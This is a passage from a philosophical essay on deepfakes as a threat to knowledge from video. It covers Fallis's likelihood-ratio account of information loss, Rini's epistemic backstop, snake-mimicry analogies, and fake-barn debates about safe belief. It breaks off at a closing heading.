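# Don Fallis on the epistemic threat of deepfakes to video evidence

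## What does Fallis say deepfakes do to our knowledge?

A deepfake is a realistic video or audio recording, made with machine learning, that appears to capture something no camera or microphone recorded. The word began as the username of a contributor to Reddit, where in 2017 hobbyists were putting film stars' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Such face swaps start from real footage, but developers now also train models that generate whole scenes from scratch. *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), uses the word for both. A deepfake's content need not be false. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Dan Cavedon-Taylor mentions an audio deepfake of John F. Kennedy giving the speech he was due to deliver on the day he was assassinated, so the words were his own although he never spoke them.

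Don Fallis is a professor of philosophy and computer science at Northeastern University who studies epistemology, the theory of knowledge. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he analyses how deepfakes affect people's ability to learn about the world from videos. He names Deborah Johnson, Luciano Floridi and Regina Rini among the philosophers who had already warned about deepfakes. He wanted to explain why the threat to knowledge is so serious.

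People constantly need to find things out but have limited time and energy, so they benefit from having some sources, such as their own eyesight, that they can trust without much checking. But they can't always be present to see events for themselves, and Fallis writes in *Seeing is not believing* that videos are then "often the next best thing". The evening news can show viewers a flood on another continent almost as if they were there.

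Anyone can make up a sentence or a sketch, but a convincing fake film used to take a studio's money and talent, which made video more reliable as evidence. Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, told New Philosopher that "random trolls on Reddit" can now make one. If fakes become cheap and easy, Fallis says in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), videos will be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

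### Three ways to end up not knowing

On the usual philosophical account, knowledge requires more than true belief. Someone who believes a horse will win because she likes its name doesn't know it will win, even if it does. Philosophers use the word "warrant" for whatever else a true belief needs to count as knowledge. They disagree about whether warrant consists of good evidence, a reliable way of forming beliefs, or something else.

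Fallis distinguishes three harms, and a video of a politician taking a bribe illustrates all of them. If the video is a deepfake and the politician never took a bribe, a viewer who believes it now has a false belief. This is the harm most people think of, and even a poor fake can sometimes cause it. In March 2022 hackers got a Ukrainian television channel to broadcast a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling his country's soldiers to lay down their arms. It was clumsy, and Zelenskyy debunked it quickly. In Northeastern University's *Deepfakes and fake news pose a growing threat to democracy, experts warn*, Fallis points out that people with a strong leaning may accept whatever confirms it, however implausible the source.

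Now suppose that the bribe did take place and the video is genuine. The viewer correctly believes it, but if deepfakes are common and she would have believed one just as readily, she is right partly by luck. Fallis claims that believing what videos show may then no longer be reliable enough to give her knowledge. Her belief would still be true, but she would lack the warrant for it and would probably never notice.

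A warier viewer may watch the same genuine video, suspect a deepfake and decline to believe it. She avoids error but misses a truth. This already happens. Police in Pennsylvania, for example, accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

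Some viewers can tell deepfakes from genuine footage, but the rest face a tradeoff between these harms. If they become more suspicious of video, they will believe fewer fakes but also reject more genuine footage. They can keep accepting genuine footage by staying trusting, but then they will also believe the fakes.

Much as Fallis does, Keith Raymond Harris distinguishes false belief, suppressed true belief and lost warrant in *Real Fakes*, and he thinks the first two arguably matter more in practice. People act on their beliefs, so a voter who is right about the bribe will vote the same way whether or not her belief counts as knowledge. Lost warrant interests epistemologists most, and it is also the harm whose existence depends most on which theory of knowledge is correct.

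Fallis traces all this to one underlying change: deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. By information he means, roughly, how strongly a video's appearance indicates that the event took place, not how much detail the picture contains. He takes this measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A video of a bribe was a strong indication of bribery when hardly anyone could fake one, but it becomes a weaker indication once anyone with a laptop can. This applies to genuine videos too, because viewers have only a video's appearance to judge by. On this view, deepfakes can therefore harm even people who never see one, by making the genuine videos they watch less informative.

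### Rini's backstop

In the same month, Rini published a companion argument about testimony, which in philosophy covers anything we learn because somebody tells us. Most of what we know comes this way, and it works tolerably well because speakers who lie or talk carelessly risk their reputations. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings have supported this system, largely unnoticed. She calls them an epistemic backstop and thinks they serve two functions.

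One use of recordings is to correct false testimony. For months in 1974, Richard Nixon and his aides publicly denied that he had any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up. Then he had to hand over a June 1972 tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018, Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese finance official, denied that he had sexually harassed a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone. He kept denying it after she released the recording, but the public did not believe him and he soon had to resign.

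Rini thinks recordings matter more for discouraging false testimony than for correcting it. Anyone who speaks about a public event knows that somebody may have recorded it, which gives even people who don't care much about honesty a reason to be careful. Her evidence for this effect is necessarily thinner than her evidence for the corrections, since lies that nobody told leave no record. She says only that she suspects people mis-testify much less than they did before recording became widespread.

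Deepfakes threaten both jobs through what Rini calls backstop crises. For example, late in an election campaign, a tape emerges of a candidate colluding with a foreign intelligence service, and the candidate insists it is fake. Experts argue over lip movements for weeks, and opinion splits along party lines. Rini's point holds whoever is right, because everyone has seen that an apparently decisive recording can reasonably be challenged, and they will wonder about the next one. After enough of these episodes, a recording has no more authority than a painting, which is only as trustworthy as the person who made it. It becomes one more piece of testimony, so it can no longer settle conflicts between other testimony.

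Rini considers the objection that photographs have been open to manipulation for a century, and Photoshop has made it easy, yet people still mostly trust what others tell them. She gives several reasons why video might be different. Moving pictures grip people more than stills do, and machine learning could let propagandists flood the internet with conflicting videos of a single event. It also lets people produce fakes quickly on demand. When a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm in 2016, the campaign said that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were convincing partly because nobody could have faked them overnight. But her best answer is that video has been the backstop for photographs as well. When a photograph looks suspicious, people ask to see the footage. If she is right, we can infer little from the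 survival of trust after Photoshop about what will happen once the footage is suspect too.

Fallis and Rini both expect genuine recordings to lose authority, but Tom Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, distinguishes them by the kind of knowledge at stake, which is knowledge from seeing for Fallis and knowledge from being told for Rini. If nobody had filmed the bribe, Fallis's argument would not apply, because there would be no video to watch. Rini's still would, since a politician who knows that people can dismiss recordings has less reason to tell the truth when a journalist asks about the money. With a video of an avalanche in an empty valley, there may be no testimony for Rini's argument to apply to, but a viewer who wants to know whether the avalanche happened still faces the problem Fallis describes.

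### The liar's dividend

Both arguments apply to what the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in 2019, the advantage a guilty person gains from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Rini imagines Nixon blaming his tape on VoCo, a program from 2017 that lets a user change the words in a voice recording by editing the transcript. In 1974 nobody would have taken such an excuse seriously. The politician who really did take the bribe can try it today, even if nobody has made a deepfake of him, as long as his audience knows that deepfakes exist. If his denial works, viewers miss a truth in the way Fallis describes. Rini's concern is that a politician who expects such a denial to work has less reason to be honest in the first place.

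Doubt about genuine footage does not always help the guilty. Rini describes how Ali Bongo, then the president of Gabon, had a stroke in 2018 and later appeared in a video that some of his opponents took for a deepfake. Some thought he was dead. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation that it was fake contributed to a failed coup.

How far any of this will go is uncertain. Rini calls her own claims about the consequences of backstop crises "speculative and somewhat vague". The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote is more critical, and calls worries of this sort the "epistemic apocalypse narrative", according to Psyche's *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*.

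### Have deepfakes harmed elections?

In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Cavedon-Taylor (2025) argues against what he calls the pessimistic view, that deepfakes will chiefly damage democratic procedures and elections. He treats Rini as its most thorough defender. He objects that if the view were true, deepfakes should have affected elections by now, and there is no evidence that they have. Two academics called it "chilling" to think what deepfakes might do to the 2020 American presidential election, but the harm they feared did not occur. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's campaign circulated fake images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, and half a year later DeSantis withdrew and endorsed Trump. Cavedon-Taylor also cites an analysis of similar attempts in ten other countries that year, which found little effect on the results. Deepfake pornography, however, has done serious and well-documented harm to women.

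A pessimist could answer that the fakes are not yet good enough. Cavedon-Taylor replies that fraudsters had already used a cloned voice to defraud a British energy company of $243,000 in 2019, and that a video which fools people glancing at their phones is good enough to spread. A fake can also hurt a candidate whom nobody believes guilty, by leaving voters with a disgusting association.

This works well against anyone who predicted that deepfakes would swing a particular vote, but less well against Rini, who says outright that her main worry is not that people will believe deepfakes. She expects a slow change in how people treat recordings and in how carefully they speak, which a tally of election results would not show. Cavedon-Taylor takes her phrase "slow-boiling" to mean that the fakes must first improve, and he refutes only that version. His cases also stop at 2024, and he concedes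 that they are few.

His explanation for why deepfakes have not done the expected damage is gloomier than the view he rejects. He argues that political life is already so full of spin, broken promises and lies that voters are skeptical of most of what they come across. Deepfakes therefore cannot make things much worse, and few people think they are worth making. But if reformers made politicians more truthful, perhaps with penalties for lying, voters would reasonably become more trusting and would then be ready to believe a well-made deepfake. Deepfakes would therefore be a reason against making politics more truthful. Cavedon-Taylor calls this position nihilism, and the predicament a catch-22.

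He means it as a pro tanto reason, one that has some weight but may be outweighed by others, and he takes no stand on whether it is. The argument assumes that trust in honest politicians would extend to anonymous videos. He grants that this is speculative and defends it only as plausible. It may well be wrong, because people used to reliable sources might grow choosier about unreliable ones. As it stands, the argument gives reformers a risk to plan for but not much reason to hold back.

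Cavedon-Taylor also would not be reassured if deepfakes became so common that people stopped believing recordings of politicians altogether. Many citizens have access to the people who govern them only through recordings, and if they couldn't believe those recordings, they would struggle to hold politicians to what they had said.

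## How can fake videos reduce the information in genuine ones?

Fallis's claim that deepfakes make even genuine videos less informative rests on a definition of information from Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals*. A signal is anything an observer can use to learn about a state of the world, such as dark clouds, a snake's stripes or a video. As Cavedon-Taylor states the definition, a signal R carries the information that S if and only if R is more probable when S is true than when S is false, or P(R|S) > P(R|not-S). Dark clouds carry the information that rain is coming because they are more common before rain than before dry weather.

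The amount of information a signal R carries about a state S grows with the likelihood ratio, P(R|S) divided by P(R|not-S). If the ratio is 1, an observer can learn nothing about S from the signal. Deepfakes increase P(R|not-S), the probability of a false positive, such as a video of a bribe that never took place. This lowers the ratio even if nothing about genuine videos has changed.

Fallis prefers Skyrms's account because it treats information as a matter of degree. On Fred Dretske's influential 1981 account, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if the probability of fire, given the smoke, is exactly 1. Video has never met that standard. Megan Hyska, in *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization*, points out that people have manipulated moving pictures since the technology began. *Deepfakes & Other Falsehoods* (2020) gives the example of *Forrest Gump*,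 whose makers used special effects in 1994 to show President Lyndon B. Johnson awarding a medal to a fictional soldier. If a signal had to guarantee the truth of S to carry information, videos would have carried none even before deepfakes, so deepfakes could not have reduced it.

### The bribe video in numbers

Let S be "the politician took a bribe", and let R be the appearance of a video that seems to show him taking it. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 5% of politicians in his position take bribes, so the prior probability of S, before anyone has seen a video, is 0.05. If he took a bribe, the probability that a video of it turns up is 0.2. If he didn't, and fakes are hard to make, the probability that such a video turns up is 0.001. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.001 = 200.

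The odds of the bribe after the video appears are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A prior probability of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by the ratio of 200 gives odds of 200 to 19, or a probability of 0.91. If deepfakes raise an innocent politician's chance of appearing in such a video to 0.02, the ratio falls to 10, the odds become 10 to 19, and the probability drops to 0.34.

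| | Chance of a video if he took a bribe | Chance of a video if he did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bribe, given the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are hard to make | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.91 |
| Fakes are easy to make | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.34 |
| Fakes are easy and cameras are more common | 0.4 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.51 |

The last row allows for the spread of phones and security cameras, which makes it more likely that somebody films a real bribe. This recovers only a little of the lost information. The video is still useful evidence even in the middle row, where seeing it makes a bribe almost seven times as probable as before.

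Skyrms's measure differs slightly from Fallis's. Skyrms divides the probability of S after the signal by its prior probability and takes the logarithm to base 2 to get an answer in bits. By that measure, the information in the video falls from about 4.2 bits to 2.8 when fakes become easy to make. The two measures always agree on whether a signal carries the information that S, and they rise and fall together if the prior stays fixed. But if half of all politicians took bribes, a video with a likelihood ratio of 200 would carry only about 1 bit on Skyrms's measure, because viewers would have less to learn. Fallis's ratio would still be 200, so it is more convenient for isolating the effect of fakes.

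The amount of information also depends on who is watching. Objectively, the politician either took the bribe or didn't, so the probability is 1 or 0. As Fallis and Peter J. Lewis note in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, the probabilities in between are from the receiver's standpoint. If a viewer can't distinguish a deepfake from genuine footage, the two are the same signal to her and carry the same amount of information. An analyst who could spot nine fakes in ten, without rejecting any genuine footage, would face a false-positive rate of 0.002 instead of 0.02, so a video that passed her inspection would have a ratio of 100 for her. Ordinary viewers may not have this advantage. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability to do so.

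### Coral snakes and king snakes

Fallis compares deepfakes to mimicry among snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and have red, yellow and black bands, which predators avoid. Some harmless king snakes have similar bands. As these king snakes become more common, the bands carry less information that a snake is venomous. Even the bands on coral snakes carry less information, although coral snakes are just as venomous as before.

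*Problems for Predictive Information* (2020), a paper on theories of animal communication, uses the example of a place where 25% of all snakes are venomous but 80% of banded snakes are. Suppose there are 100 snakes. Of the 25 venomous ones, 20 have bands, and so do 5 of the 75 harmless ones. A venomous snake is therefore 12 times as likely to have bands as a harmless one, which is a likelihood ratio of 12. If the number of harmless snakes with bands rises to 20, a banded snake is as likely to be harmless as venomous, but the ratio is still 3. The bands carry some information until 60 harmless snakes have them, when 80% of each group has bands and a banded snake is no more likely to be venomous than any other snake. Similarly, a video of a politician taking a bribe can still carry information when most such videos are fake. It carries none only when an innocent politician is as likely as a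 guilty one to appear in such a video.

In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis observe that a predator that sees the bands learns something true, that it has met either a coral snake or a mimic. A viewer who knows about deepfakes can likewise correctly conclude that either the politician took a bribe or somebody faked the video, but she can't decide how to vote without some idea of which is more probable.

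### What keeps signals honest

Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes reduce the information in photographs and videos and that this does some epistemic harm, but they deny that the threat is serious. Animals use signals successfully despite widespread mimicry, because several mechanisms keep most signals honest. Atencia-Linares and Artiga think similar mechanisms protect photography. They concentrate on photographs because these are easier to fake than videos, so a defence that works for photographs should work even better for video.

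One safeguard is a common interest between the sender and receiver of a signal. Nestlings and their parents both benefit when the nestlings survive, so a nestling that begs for food is usually hungry. Much photography also involves a common interest, since people who put together family albums or illustrate rental listings generally want the pictures to show how things look, and so do the people who view them.

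Animals also use signals that their bodies make hard to fake. When two funnel-web spiders compete for a web, they vibrate it, and each spider's vibration depends on its weight. If one outweighs the other by 10% or more, the lighter one retreats. It can do very little to seem heavier, although a scientist can make it win by putting a weight on its back. Atencia-Linares and Artiga see a similar constraint in Polaroids, which leave few opportunities for tampering, and more generally in the way cameras work automatically.

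Signals can also stay reliable when faking them is harder or riskier than sending them honestly, even if faking isn't very hard in itself. A peacock's tail takes a lot of energy to grow and makes the bird easier to catch, so only a strong male can sustain a fine one. A child can take a snapshot with a phone, but the photographer Jerry Uelsmann used up to twelve enlargers to make a composite image, and convincing work in Photoshop still takes skill. Apps such as FaceApp, which transform a face at a click, are an exception, but Atencia-Linares and Artiga reply that most of them work only on close-ups of faces.

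Finally, some animals punish cheats. Rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and doesn't call the others. Similarly, news organisations and scientific journals penalise contributors who doctor pictures, and Kendall Jenner's Twitter followers criticised her in 2021 for posting an altered photograph of herself.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that each of these mechanisms has gaps, but they think that together they keep fakes rare relative to honest pictures. In their view, information loss is serious only if the mechanisms fail and the fakes that get through are also harmful to believe. They say Fallis needs to argue that we are heading towards that situation. This is fair, because his definition establishes the direction of the change but not its size. If deepfakes raised the false-positive rate in the bribe example only from 0.001 to 0.002, the video would still make the bribe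 84% probable.

These safeguards are weakest for videos like the one of the bribe. The person who posts it may be a rival of the politician, with no interest in accuracy, and may be anonymous and so hard to punish. A camera's workings constrain only what comes out of a camera, and someone watching a video on her phone often can't tell whether it did. The honesty of most family photos doesn't help her either, because the likelihood ratio for bribe videos depends on how often they appear when there was a bribe and when there wasn't. How much information such videos carry therefore depends heavily on whether faking them is still difficult or expensive.

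### Is a convincing fake still hard to make?

In 2022, according to Atencia-Linares and Artiga, a convincing deepfake took a graphics processing unit (a chip suited to machine learning), skill in editing graphics and dubbing sound, considerable time, and a lot of good footage of two people who looked fairly similar. That describes a face swap. Users of video generators such as Google's Veo 3, from 2025, type a description and leave the computing to the company, so they don't need their own graphics chip, a talent for dubbing or a lookalike. imgix, a firm that sells image software, says on its blog that such generators produce whole scenes from nothing, with dialogue and ambient noise, though a vendor's blog is poor evidence of how many viewers the results would fool.

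Their premise about equipment and skill is therefore out of date for invented scenes. It may still partly hold for fakes of a particular politician, since reproducing a familiar face and voice is harder than making up a stranger, and a company can set its generator to block such requests. But forgers have plenty of public footage of politicians to work from, and even a crude fake can mislead some people.

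The comparison has a further problem, which would remain even if deepfakes still took as much work as they did in 2022. Atencia-Linares and Artiga compare the cost of a fake with the cost of photographing whatever is in front of the camera. But a genuine video of a bribe requires somebody to be filming when the money changes hands. Genuine footage of secret events has always been hard to get, and a fake may now be cheaper. If there was no bribe, the politician's rival can't get genuine footage at all, so he only has to decide whether a fake is worth the expense and the risk of exposure.

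Atencia-Linares and Artiga allow that this could happen. They call the reliability of photographs contingent and say viewers might come to react differently to photographs and videos if honest and dishonest ones became equally easy to make. In 2022, they saw no reason to think the threat was serious. Making videos easy to fake doesn't guarantee that fake videos of bribes will become common, since most people don't want to make one and some who do will fear punishment. But the difficulty of faking video now gives much less protection than they supposed.

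### When believing a video pays

Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that it could be rational to go on trusting pictures even if fakes outnumbered honest ones. Some flowers imitate others but have no pollen. An insect that visits one of these wastes a little effort, but an insect that avoided every flower that looked like that would miss a lot of food. The insect may therefore do better to keep visiting even if most of the flowers are mimics. If the mimics were carnivorous, even a few could make visiting too dangerous to be worthwhile. For videos, they imagine that most are fake but that most of the fakes show cats in funny situations. People would form some false beliefs about cats, but these would do very little harm.

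The same reasoning can be applied to the bribe video, using the odds from the table.

A viewer benefits on average from believing the video if the probability that it is genuine, multiplied by the gain from a correct belief, exceeds the probability that it is fake, multiplied by the loss from a mistaken one. The gain includes whatever the viewer would have lost by missing a real bribe. At odds of 10 to 19 that the video is genuine, the loss must be less than 10/19, or about 0.53, of the gain. When fakes were hard to make, the odds were 200 to 19, so believing the video was beneficial even if the loss was ten times the gain. With more cameras, the loss must be less than about 1.05 times the gain.

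Cat videos pass this test easily. A voter might think that abandoning an honest politician is about as bad as abandoning a corrupt one is good. For her, believing the video would have been well worth the risk before deepfakes, would not be worth it at a probability of 0.34, and would barely be worth it with the extra cameras. A juror who thinks it much worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one would need a much higher probability. So the argument works well for videos on which little depends, but people most want video evidence when mistakes would do serious harm.

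It also relies on a broader sense of "reliable" than Fallis's. Atencia-Linares and Artiga call a signal reliable if receivers do better, on average, by taking it to be true than by ignoring it. A hawk that avoids every banded snake may do well even if only a third of them are venomous, because a wrong guess could kill it and other food is available. That doesn't mean the hawk knows which snakes are venomous, and Fallis is concerned with knowledge. Human viewers can also do more than believe a video or ignore it. At 0.34, a voter could reasonably call for an investigation without believing that the politician is guilty.

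### Do fakes need genuine videos?

Atencia-Linares and Artiga also argue that deepfakes are parasitic on genuine images. They compare them to king snakes, whose bands protect them only because predators have learned to avoid the similar bands of venomous coral snakes. If mimics became too common, predators would stop avoiding the bands and the mimics would lose their advantage, so evolution tends to produce a balance between honest signals and fakes. In the same way, they argue, deepfakes would vanish if people stopped relying on photographs and videos. Cavedon-Taylor finds the idea that deepfakes may cause their own demise in several papers in the collection his survey introduces.

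Field experiments give the biological half of this argument some support. Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* reports that David Pfennig and colleagues placed 1,200 plasticine snakes inside the coral snake's range and north of it. As they predicted, predators attacked the king snake's pattern more often where there were no coral snakes.

But a signal can keep working long after its honest users have disappeared. Coral snakes disappeared from the Sandhills of North Carolina around 1960. Pfennig and Christopher Akcali expected the local king snakes to resemble them less over the following decades, but The Scientist reports that the resemblance became closer. While coral snakes were common, predators avoided even poor imitations. Once coral snakes were rare, predators took more risks, and the less convincing mimics lost their protection. *Problems for Predictive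 Information* points out that, on Skyrms's account, the bands carried the information after 1960 that a snake was not venomous, yet they continued to deter predators.

People can therefore keep trusting a signal after it has stopped carrying information. If viewers behaved like the Sandhills predators, they would keep believing videos that no longer deserved it, and as they grew more cautious they would reject only the less convincing fakes. People should adjust faster than predators do, because they can read about deepfakes in the news. But a stable balance guarantees only that enough trust remains to make faking worthwhile, and video's likelihood ratio could still be far lower than it used to be.

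Some people who make deepfakes don't need viewers to trust video. Cavedon-Taylor notes that Fallis considers deepfakes meant to spread doubt about what reputable news agencies report. Their makers succeed if viewers stop believing genuine footage, whereas king snakes don't benefit when predators stop fearing their bands. Pornographic deepfakes can also find an audience that knows they are fake, so their makers would have little reason to stop if people no longer trusted video.

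## Does less information mean that viewers no longer know?

Even if deepfakes make genuine videos less informative, viewers may still gain knowledge from them. Information comes in degrees, but philosophers usually treat knowledge as something a person either has or lacks. A viewer can hardly know about the bribe once easy fakes have made it only 34% probable on her evidence. But if she knew about it when it was 91% probable, it isn't obvious that she would lose that knowledge if false positives merely doubled and the probability fell to 84%.

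The simplest way to connect less information to a loss of knowledge is to assume that knowledge requires a certain amount of information. Harris, who treats information and evidence as equivalent, suggests in *Real Fakes* that a lifelike video of a politician's gaffe may once have been enough for viewers to know about the gaffe but may not be enough now. Fallis's remark that belief in videos may no longer be reliable enough for knowledge also relies on a threshold. Neither of them says how much is enough, or how far above that level video used to be. If it was far above, video could carry much less information than before and still give viewers knowledge.

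A high probability doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has overwhelming evidence that it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows this before she checks the result. Most people would say that she knows once she has read the winning number in a newspaper, even though the newspaper might misprint it more often than once in a million times.

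Another proposal is that a person knows something only if she can rule out the relevant alternatives, the realistic ways her evidence might be misleading her. In an example of Barry Stroud's, a man who has taken a hallucinogenic drug seems to see leaves all over his bed. To know that they are there, he has to rule out that he is hallucinating, even if there really are leaves on the bed. A sober man wouldn't normally have to. Matthew Carlson argues that deepfakes introduce relevant alternatives for many of our beliefs. Someone who watches the bribe video would then have to rule out that it is a deepfake, even if the politician did take the bribe. But this doesn't settle the question, because we still need to know when the possibility of a deepfake becomes relevant.

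### When do fakes destroy warrant?

Harris considers three answers to the question of what has to be true of a viewer's surroundings for fakes to deprive her of warrant, without taking a side on what warrant is.

On the existence view, fakes destroy warrant when enough of them exist, as Fallis's comparison with snakes suggests. Harris objects with an example in which, shortly before an election, a genuine video shows a politician using a slur and a viewer believes it. No deepfakes of this kind exist, but the politician's opponents were about to make one and dropped the plan only when the genuine video turned up. The viewer could very easily have believed a fake, and Harris thinks this matters to whether she knows that the politician used the slur.

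On the ability view, fakes destroy warrant as soon as people are able to make them. Counterfeit money makes this view appealing, because if anyone could easily forge a banknote, its appearance would be poor evidence that it was genuine, even if hardly anyone had forged one yet. But Harris thinks the ability view makes knowledge too scarce. Many people can doctor a photograph convincingly and everyone can lie, yet we still learn things from photographs and from what people tell us. Film studios could also fake footage long before deepfakes, so the ability isn't new. Harris also thinks fakes are a greater threat to what we learn from a video of a politician using a slur than from one of him uttering a platitude, even though the platitude is no harder to fake.

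Fallis therefore defends the propensity view, on which warrant is at risk when fakes tend to turn up in an environment, even if there are none yet. That tendency depends on how able and motivated people are to put fakes there, and how able and motivated others are to remove them. A politician's rivals have a motive to fake a video of the politician using a slur, but little reason to fake one of the politician uttering a platitude. Because motives matter, fakes usually threaten our knowledge of politicians more than our knowledge of our friends, unless we have friends who are skilled at making fake videos as pranks. In a society of saints, people could still learn from video even if everyone owned deepfake software, because no one would be tempted to use it. Cheap software matters in our society because it gives more people sufficient reason to make a fake.

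The comparison between the slur and the platitude is weaker than it looks, because politicians utter platitudes so often that a viewer has good reason to believe one has done it even without a video. A fairer comparison would be with something as rare as the slur but harmless, such as a politician wearing odd socks. Rivals would have much less reason to fake a video of the socks than of the slur, so Harris's conclusion still holds.

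His view also fits Fallis's formula better than the snake example does. The probability of a false positive can be high before anyone has made a fake, and the number of fakes in circulation is only evidence of that probability.

Harris adds that a fake matters only if it is relevant to what the viewer wants to know. Most deepfakes are pornographic, and he thinks these do little to undermine what people learn from a video of a politician's speech, just as fake barns wouldn't stop a driver from recognising a cow. He admits that he can't state a principle for deciding which fakes are relevant. If a video shows a politician using a slur, the relevant fakes could be those of that politician, of politicians using slurs, or of anyone using slurs. This is a serious gap, because how much knowledge viewers lose depends on which fakes count.

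To threaten a viewer's knowledge, a fake also has to be convincing to that viewer, so one that fools a casual viewer may not threaten what a forensic analyst knows. And it has to be likely to turn up where the viewer might see it. Harris imagines a billionaire who fills inaccessible bunkers with barn façades, which wouldn't affect what anyone knows about barns elsewhere. Similarly, a deepfake that never leaves its maker's hard drive doesn't threaten other people's knowledge. Platforms can therefore protect knowledge by removing fakes, even if they can't stop people from making them.

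Harris expects people to fake mainly what is of broad interest or emotionally charged, so dull content should usually be genuine. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but it may not stay true. In Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, someone who works in social epistemology describes falling for two political deepfakes in December 2025 and being unprepared for their "utter banality". One was an image of Trump walking down a hallway with a walker, which hints at frailty, so its maker may still have had a political motive. But as faking becomes easier, people will need less of a motive to do it, and viewers will have less reason to trust a video because it is dull.

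### A real barn among fakes

Long before deepfakes, philosophers were arguing about whether people know something when they are right but could easily have been wrong. Their best-known example is a story that Alvin Goldman published in 1976 and credited to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving with his son through countryside that, unknown to him, is full of façades that look just like barns from the road. He happens to point to the only real barn and tells his son that it is a barn. The question is whether Henry knows this.

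Most epistemologists say Henry doesn't know he sees a barn, and one common explanation is that his belief isn't safe. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Philosophers often describe this using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A world is close to ours if it differs only a little from ours. In some close worlds, Henry looks at a façade further down the road and believes just as firmly that he sees a barn.

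Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) applies the fake-barn story to video. If deepfakes are widespread and a viewer can't tell them from genuine footage, a genuine video may give her a true belief, but she could easily have watched a deepfake and formed a false one. That makes her belief unsafe, so if knowledge requires safety, she doesn't know what the video showed her.

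In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023), the philosopher Taylor Matthews constructs two cases of this kind. In one, a radiologist called Derek examines a scan for lung cancer and correctly concludes that it shows no tumour. He doesn't know that a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. The case has some basis in fact. In a 2019 experiment that Matthews cites, radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90% of the time. Even after the researchers told them about the fakes, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the altered scans.

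The other case concerns twins, Casey and Adam, who have watched only genuine videos on YouTube. YouTube's algorithm could easily have shown Casey deepfakes that she would have taken for genuine, but it would not have shown Adam any. So Casey's beliefs are unsafe and Adam's are safe.

### How Pritchard's theory leads to scepticism

Matthews uses these cases to test Duncan Pritchard's theory of knowledge. On this theory, a person knows something if her true belief owes enough to her cognitive abilities, such as good eyesight, and there is no close possible world in which she forms a false belief on the same basis. Henry's eyesight is fine, but he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have looked at a façade and mistaken it for one.

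Pritchard measures the risk of error by how little would have to change for the error to happen, rather than by its probability. He uses this to explain the lottery case. A win is very improbable, but only a few balls would have to fall differently, so a ticket holder who believes she will lose could easily have been wrong. A careful newspaper, however, would have to make several mistakes before it printed the wrong number.

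Matthews argues that the same feature threatens knowledge from video. Suppose the hacker has altered only one scan in the batch, or the algorithm has only one deepfake to show Casey. An error is now improbable but could easily have happened, since Derek need only have picked up the altered scan. On Pritchard's theory, neither Derek nor Casey knows. Matthews thinks most people who watch videos online are in a similar position, because they rarely come across a sophisticated deepfake but easily could. They therefore don't know what genuine online videos show them, even if nearly all their beliefs are true. Matthews calls this local scepticism because it applies to only one source of knowledge.

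Pritchard could avoid this by measuring risk as a probability, but Matthews points out that he would then lose his explanation of the lottery case. Pritchard could also say that deepfakes will lead people to suspend judgement instead of forming false beliefs. His theory counts only false beliefs as errors, so a student who remembers the date of the Battle of Hastings can know it even if she might easily have lost confidence and formed no belief about it. But people who suspend judgement about videos don't gain knowledge from them either. They would also have to give up many sources of information, from historical footage to videos of wedding venues.

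Fallis could instead accept the scepticism. He has said that a theory isn't wrong merely because it leads to scepticism, which may be warranted. Matthews replies that Fallis would then have to explain how we can depend on online videos as much as we do. Such an explanation seems possible, because people also depend on weather forecasts without knowing that it will rain.

Matthews has more difficulty extending the conclusion about Casey to everyone else. Matthews argues that a world with a single deepfake in it is much like our own online surroundings, so the error must be close. But how close an error is depends on how easily a particular viewer could have watched a fake, given her own circumstances, and not on how much the imagined world resembles ours. A deepfake that the algorithm would never have shown her is as remote from her as the façades in the billionaire's bunkers. Someone who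 watches only recordings of her local choir can perhaps claim that fakes are this remote, but someone who scrolls through political clips from strangers can hardly do so now that a specialist has fallen for two fakes in a week.

The result also depends on what counts as forming a belief on the same basis. If the basis is watching a video online, a single convincing fake that a viewer could easily have seen could make everything the viewer learns this way unsafe, whatever the fake is about. If the basis is watching a certain broadcaster's footage of a speech, fakes on other sites don't matter. Pritchard's theory can't be applied to online video as a whole until this is settled, and Harris concedes that philosophers have struggled to say which possible worlds count.

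### Greco's alternative, and better viewers

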